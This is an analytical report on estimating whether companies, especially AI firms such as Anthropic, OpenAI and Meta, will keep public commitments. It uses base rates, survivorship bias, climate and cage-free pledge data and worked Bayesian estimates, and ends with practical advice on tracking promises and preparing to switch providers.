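| Change | Visible harm | Organised customers | Ready alternative | Not yet in force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unity's install fee, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for future games | Yes | Cut back, then cancelled |
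| Reddit's API prices, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Went ahead |
| GPT-4o's removal, August 2025 | Yes | Loosely | Other chatbots, but not the same model | No | Reversed for paying users for six months |
| Anthropic's training on chats, 2025 | Little | No | Few | Yes | Went ahead |
| GPT-4o's retirement, February 2026 | Yes | Yes, but few | Other chatbots, but not the same model | Yes | Went ahead |
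| OpenAI's Pentagon deal, 2026 | Little for most users | Loosely | Yes | No | Wording changed, deal kept |
| Meta's business terms, 2026 | Yes, once lawyers had read them | Yes | No | Yes | Paused |

Comparing these seven well-known cases suggests how the conditions work, but it can't establish a rule, especially since the conditions were drawn from the cases' results. The comparison also leaves out quiet complaints that companies ignored.

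A company can usually abandon a planned change easily, because it does not yet depend on the revenue the change would bring. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it reversed course in August 2025, but it was still running the model for developers and could restore it within days. The Pentagon contract was much harder to abandon, and OpenAI changed only the contract's wording.

Reddit's moderators protested before the new prices took effect, but they failed because they had nowhere else to take their forums. Few publishers could do without Facebook and Instagram either, yet Meta's customers succeeded, largely because competition law gives some protection to customers who cannot leave a dominant company. A British competition case can end in a fine of up to 10% of a company's turnover, which Meta would find harder to ignore than a boycott.

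Protesters also have to stay organised. Manic expects the pushback against Meta to be less effective next time, and GPT-4o's second removal shows how protest can weaken. OpenAI waited until most people had moved to newer models, announced the date in advance and faced a smaller group of customers. Meta's publishers are better placed to keep protesting because they have permanent trade bodies and lawyers. The CMA will also still be gathering evidence in January 2027, so Meta can't count on its critics having moved on if it brings the terms back this winter.

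## Estimating whether a present commitment will last

Unity's install fee and Reddit's API prices are easy to remember because they angered many customers. Someone who judges a new promise by cases like these will probably expect too many reversals, since journalists have little to write about when a company keeps its word.

Suppose companies make 200 promises and break 40, and journalists write about 30 of the broken promises and 10 of the kept ones. A reader who counts the articles would conclude that companies break 75% of their promises, when the true figure is 20%.

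*Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, deliberately collects only AI companies' broken promises and inconsistent statements. It includes a case in which Sam Altman changed which dangers of AI he said he feared most, although this broke no promise. The collection can help someone find cases to study, but calculating a rate of broken promises would also require a matching list of promises that companies kept.

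A base rate, meaning how often something happened in comparable past cases, should come from a list of cases chosen without regard to their outcomes. The cases also have to resemble the promise in question. In Dmitrenko's survey of open-source projects, for example, adverse changes were about 18 times as common at venture-funded projects controlled by one company as at foundation-governed projects without venture funding. The record of the foundation-governed projects would therefore be a poor guide to a venture-funded company.

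Recent promises are hard to judge because they have had little time to fail. One solution is to divide the number of reversals by the total number of years all the promises have lasted, including those still in force. For example, WhatsApp's users heard four promises in early 2014. Three stopped being true after 1.9, 2.5 and 11.3 years, and the fourth has lasted 12.8 years so far. That is three reversals in 28.5 years, or about 10.5% a year. One famous company is a poor sample, but the same method would work with a more representative one.

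### What happened to whole sets of pledges

The study of AI companies' White House commitments measured what the companies had disclosed by one date, so it can't supply a yearly rate. The data on climate pledges are better. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies with targets to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 (60.8%) met their targets, 88 (8.5%) missed them, and 320 (30.7%) stopped reporting on them without disclosing the outcome.

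The success rate depends heavily on how one counts those 320 companies. Among the 721 companies that reported a result, 88% succeeded. If all 320 failed, the overall rate would be only 61%. The true rate is probably in between. Some of the missing targets were for a company's total emissions, and Jiang and colleagues could check these against the companies' published emissions data. They found that 63.2% of the companies they checked would have missed their targets. If the same share applied to all 320, about 72% of the 1,041 companies would have cut their emissions as promised.

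When 2020 arrived, the financial statements of Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention its climate target for that year, and the airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Jiang and colleagues think some companies were replacing old targets with more ambitious ones, so dropping a target isn't always a retreat. But replacing a target before its deadline makes it harder for the public to learn whether the company would have met it.

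Press coverage made these pledges look more reliable than they were. Journalists reported on 48 of the successes, three of the failures and none of the disappearances, so news readers would have seen a success rate of 94%. News coverage probably exaggerates the risk to promises whose breach angers customers and hides the risk to promises that few people check.

Jiang and colleagues found that share prices did not react significantly when companies missed their targets. In their main comparison, environmental ratings did not fall significantly either, even though they had improved when companies announced the targets. In countries that required environmental reporting, fewer companies met their targets because more of the targets disappeared. The researchers suggest that dropping a target may harm a company less than missing it. California's SB 53 gives AI companies a similar reason to lower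 a safety standard before they break it.

The study relies on companies' own reports and leaves out companies that stopped reporting to the database altogether. Both could make the results look better than they were. The pandemic may have helped some companies meet their targets and hindered others, but it can't explain most of the disappearances, because only 15% happened in 2020.

Pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens show how much a fulfillment rate can depend on when it is measured. Many food companies made these pledges under pressure from animal welfare groups, and 2025 was the most common deadline. In *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, Sarfas (2025) reported for the campaign group The Humane League that companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by 2024. She thought this was a good sign for the pledges due in 2025.

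The next results were much worse. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* reports that by February 2026 companies had fulfilled 64% of all pledges due by 2025. That figure includes the earlier pledges, so the rate for those due in 2025 must have been lower. Companies that found the change easy had probably chosen earlier deadlines, and those that missed an early deadline also had more time to catch up.

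Foodservice Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked* describes a separate audit by Compassion in World Farming, which found that companies had fulfilled 48% of the 415 pledges due in 2025. Most of the others were late rather than abandoned. Of all 852 pledges in the audit, companies had withdrawn 50, removed the deadline from 29 and postponed 61, about 16% in total. Companies that reported their progress had, on average, completed 85% of the change they had pledged.

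Companies did far worse on the Better Chicken Commitment, which requires slower-growing breeds, more space and several other changes. Faunalytics reports that they had fulfilled 6% of the pledges due by 2025. The chicken pledge is newer than the egg pledge, which explains some of the gap, but it is also harder to keep.

Companies also keep the same pledge better in some places than in others. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from campaigners, says Unilever reports that all the eggs it buys in Europe and North America are cage-free, compared with 7% in Asia and Oceania in 2023. Unilever has said it will end its global pledge. European law and several American states restrict cages, which may explain part of the difference.

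Another problem is that a count of companies can overstate progress if the largest egg buyers are furthest behind, as a commenter noted on the forum post *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments*. The same applies to AI, where one decision by OpenAI can affect more than a billion people.

### How far these results carry over to AI

Anthropic's promise to keep ads out of Claude is easier to keep than an emissions target, because Anthropic only has to not sell ads, while a company may have to rebuild its factories to cut emissions and can fail despite trying. But the promise has no end date, so Anthropic has to keep it through every future budget crisis and change of management. The products and finances of AI companies also change faster than those of egg farms.

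Many climate promises, like many AI promises, remain largely untested. Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) reports that rollbacks of net-zero targets "remain the exception". But many of those targets are decades away, so companies have not yet had to pay most of the cost of meeting them.

The percentages for egg and emissions pledges are therefore a poor guide to AI companies, but the patterns are more useful. Companies kept easier promises more often, and early results made the egg pledges look more likely to be kept than they were. An AI company's promise not to train on business data may look reliable for the same reason if the company has so far given up little by keeping it.

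### A worked estimate

Suppose, for illustration, that companies reverse half of comparable promises within eight years, and that the risk is the same every year. They then reverse about 8% of the remaining promises each year, and 23% of the original promises within three years. More generally, if companies reverse half of their promises in *h* years with the same constant risk, they reverse a share of 1 − 0.5^(*t*/*h*) within *t* years.

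The eight-year figure is an assumption, though it is close to the 46% that Dmitrenko found among venture-funded projects under one company's control between 2018 and 2026. The steady risk is a simplification, because reversals probably cluster around events such as a takeover, a share sale or a sudden fall in growth.

The next step is to add evidence about the particular company. Suppose a sign of pressure, such as a large operating loss, appears in 60% of the cases where a company reverses its promise but only 20% of the others. Of 1,000 promises, companies reverse 229 within three years and keep 771. The sign appears in 137 of the reversals and 154 of the other cases. The chance of a reversal is therefore 137 out of 291, or 47%, when the company shows the sign, and 92 out of 709, or 13%, when it doesn't.

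The 47% estimate assumes that the sign is three times as common among reversed commitments as among kept ones. It would be the same if the sign appeared in 30% of reversed commitments and 10% of kept ones. A sign that is less common among reversed commitments, as a binding contract might be, lowers the estimated risk. The table shows how the three-year risk changes with these assumptions.

| Time for companies to reverse half of promises | No further evidence | Reassuring sign, one-third as common among reversals | Warning sign, twice as common | Warning sign, three times as common |
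|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 41% | 19% | 58% | 67% |
| 8 years | 23% | 9% | 37% | 47% |
| 16 years | 12% | 4% | 22% | 29% |

With a warning sign, the estimate ranges from 22% to 67%. We have too little evidence about AI companies to tell which row or column of the table is right, so a range reflects the evidence better than a single number would.

A second warning sign may add little information if it has the same cause as the first. If the company showed a second, unrelated sign that was also three times as common among reversals, the estimate would rise from 47% to 73%. But an operating loss and new borrowing may both reflect the same shortage of money, in which case the estimate should stay near 47%.

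### Four commitments now in force

The ranges below cover the three years to December 2029. They are judgements, made by adjusting the illustrative 23% up or down based on the evidence about each company.

| Commitment | What would count as a reversal | What binds the company | Early sign of change | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude stays free of ads | Anthropic shows ads to users who did not ask for them | A blog post and its own advertising campaign | A cheaper plan with ads, or fees from shops | 10–25% |
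| ChatGPT's answers stay separate from ads | OpenAI sells places inside answers, labelled or not | A published principle and laws against deception | Ads that look more like answers, or new wording | 25–45% |
| OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default | OpenAI starts doing so for its ordinary business customers | Contracts | Wider exceptions, or moving small firms to consumer terms | 3–10% |
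| Meta keeps publishing open weights | A year passes without open weights for any of its leading models | Nothing, for future models | Longer delays or stricter licences | 35–60% |

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that ads tend to spread once a company relies on the revenue, and that even ads kept apart from answers would encourage Anthropic to maximize the time people spend with Claude. But Anthropic left itself some room by writing that ads users choose to see might avoid some of these problems. And if shops paid Anthropic a fee for each purchase Claude made at a user's request, Anthropic would have a reason to steer users towards those shops even without ads.

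Anthropic's commercials were firmer than its blog post. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* quotes their slogan, "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The company's charter adds little protection, because its stated purpose doesn't rule out advertising. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company exists to develop and look after advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity is better off in the long run.

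Advertisers would gain from access to Claude's users, as would Anthropic's shareholders if ads raised profits. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, Rijo (2026) found no sign in the company's October filing that it planned to sell ads. A week later, his *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reported a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million and $895.4 billion in computing commitments. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that the share listing and these commitments could test the company's refusal to sell ads.

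The loss is a warning sign, but ads would do little to relieve the financial pressure. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to $68 billion a year. ChatGPT's ads were earning about $2 billion a year before the holidays. Even if Anthropic matched that despite having far fewer free users, its revenue would rise by only about 3%. The estimate therefore stays near or below the starting 23% instead of rising to 47%.

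The risk is greater for ChatGPT, because it already carries ads and an advertiser would probably pay more for a place in the answer than for a box below it. OpenAI has loosened several advertising rules within a year and will probably miss its 2026 revenue target. But paid answers could drive away users who rely on ChatGPT's advice, and hiding the payment would expose OpenAI to deception suits from the Federal Trade Commission and the states.

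Most of the 25–45% is therefore the chance that OpenAI will sell labelled places inside answers. Secret payments are much less likely, perhaps below 5%, but outsiders would struggle to detect them. If nobody reports any by 2029, that will be only weak evidence that there were none.

OpenAI would gain useful training data by breaking its promise not to train on business customers' files, but it could lose those customers and might owe them damages. It would more probably weaken the promise for small customers with few lawyers than drop it entirely. A business that uses several AI companies is exposed to a reversal by any of them. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had an independent 5% chance of reversing this promise, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 14%. In practice the chances are linked, because if one company changed its terms and kept its customers, the others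 would be more likely to follow.

Meta is the hardest to predict because it changed direction twice in 2026. Its API business gives it a reason to keep future models private, but open releases help it attract developers. It could also stop releasing open models for a year and then start again.

### Common mistakes

Someone making these estimates can easily count the wrong thing or count the same evidence twice.

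- A clarified rule is not a reversal unless it takes away something the company had promised. Anthropic took nothing away in April 2026 when it clarified that it was free to pause development whenever it chose.
- An old promise may still be untested if keeping it has never cost the company much.
- Silence proves neither success nor failure, as the missing emissions targets showed.
- One announcement can contain several promises, as WhatsApp's did in 2014, and each needs its own verdict.
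- The comparison group may already include the warning sign. If the base rate comes from loss-making companies, raising the estimate because this company makes a loss counts the same evidence twice.

### Keeping watch and keeping a way out

According to The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS*, some food companies have quietly removed their cage-free deadlines from their websites. Anyone who relies on an AI company's promise should save their own dated copy of it, along with the privacy policy, help pages and settings screens. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps copies of many public pages, but it may record a change weeks late and can't capture pages that require a login.

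A free text-comparison tool can then show every word that changed between two versions. Small edits matter, as when Meta deleted "train" from its proposed business terms but kept "develop".

A useful record of a promise includes its exact words, any exceptions, the default setting, and who made it, when and where. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on what they have done to keep a commitment, for instance six months after making it. If a company agrees to do this, the record should also include the date the report is due, since a missing report may be the first sign that the company has quietly stopped keeping the commitment.

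It also helps to write down the estimate, with a deadline and a clear description of what would count as a reversal. Someone who has given each of 20 promises a 20% chance of being reversed can check later whether about four of them were.

A customer can then use the estimate to decide how much to spend on preparing to switch. Suppose that a sudden move to another AI company would cost a small business $50,000, and that it could avoid this cost by spending $5,000 a year to keep a second company's model tested and ready. Over three years, the preparation costs $15,000, so it saves money on average if the chance of having to move over those three years is above 30%. The expected loss without preparation is $11,500 if the chance is 23%, and $23,500 if it is 47%.

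A business that could not survive a sudden $50,000 bill should prepare even at a 23% risk. Precautions that take very little effort make sense at much lower risks. Examples are exporting important chats every few months and keeping prompts and documents in a format that another company's model can use.
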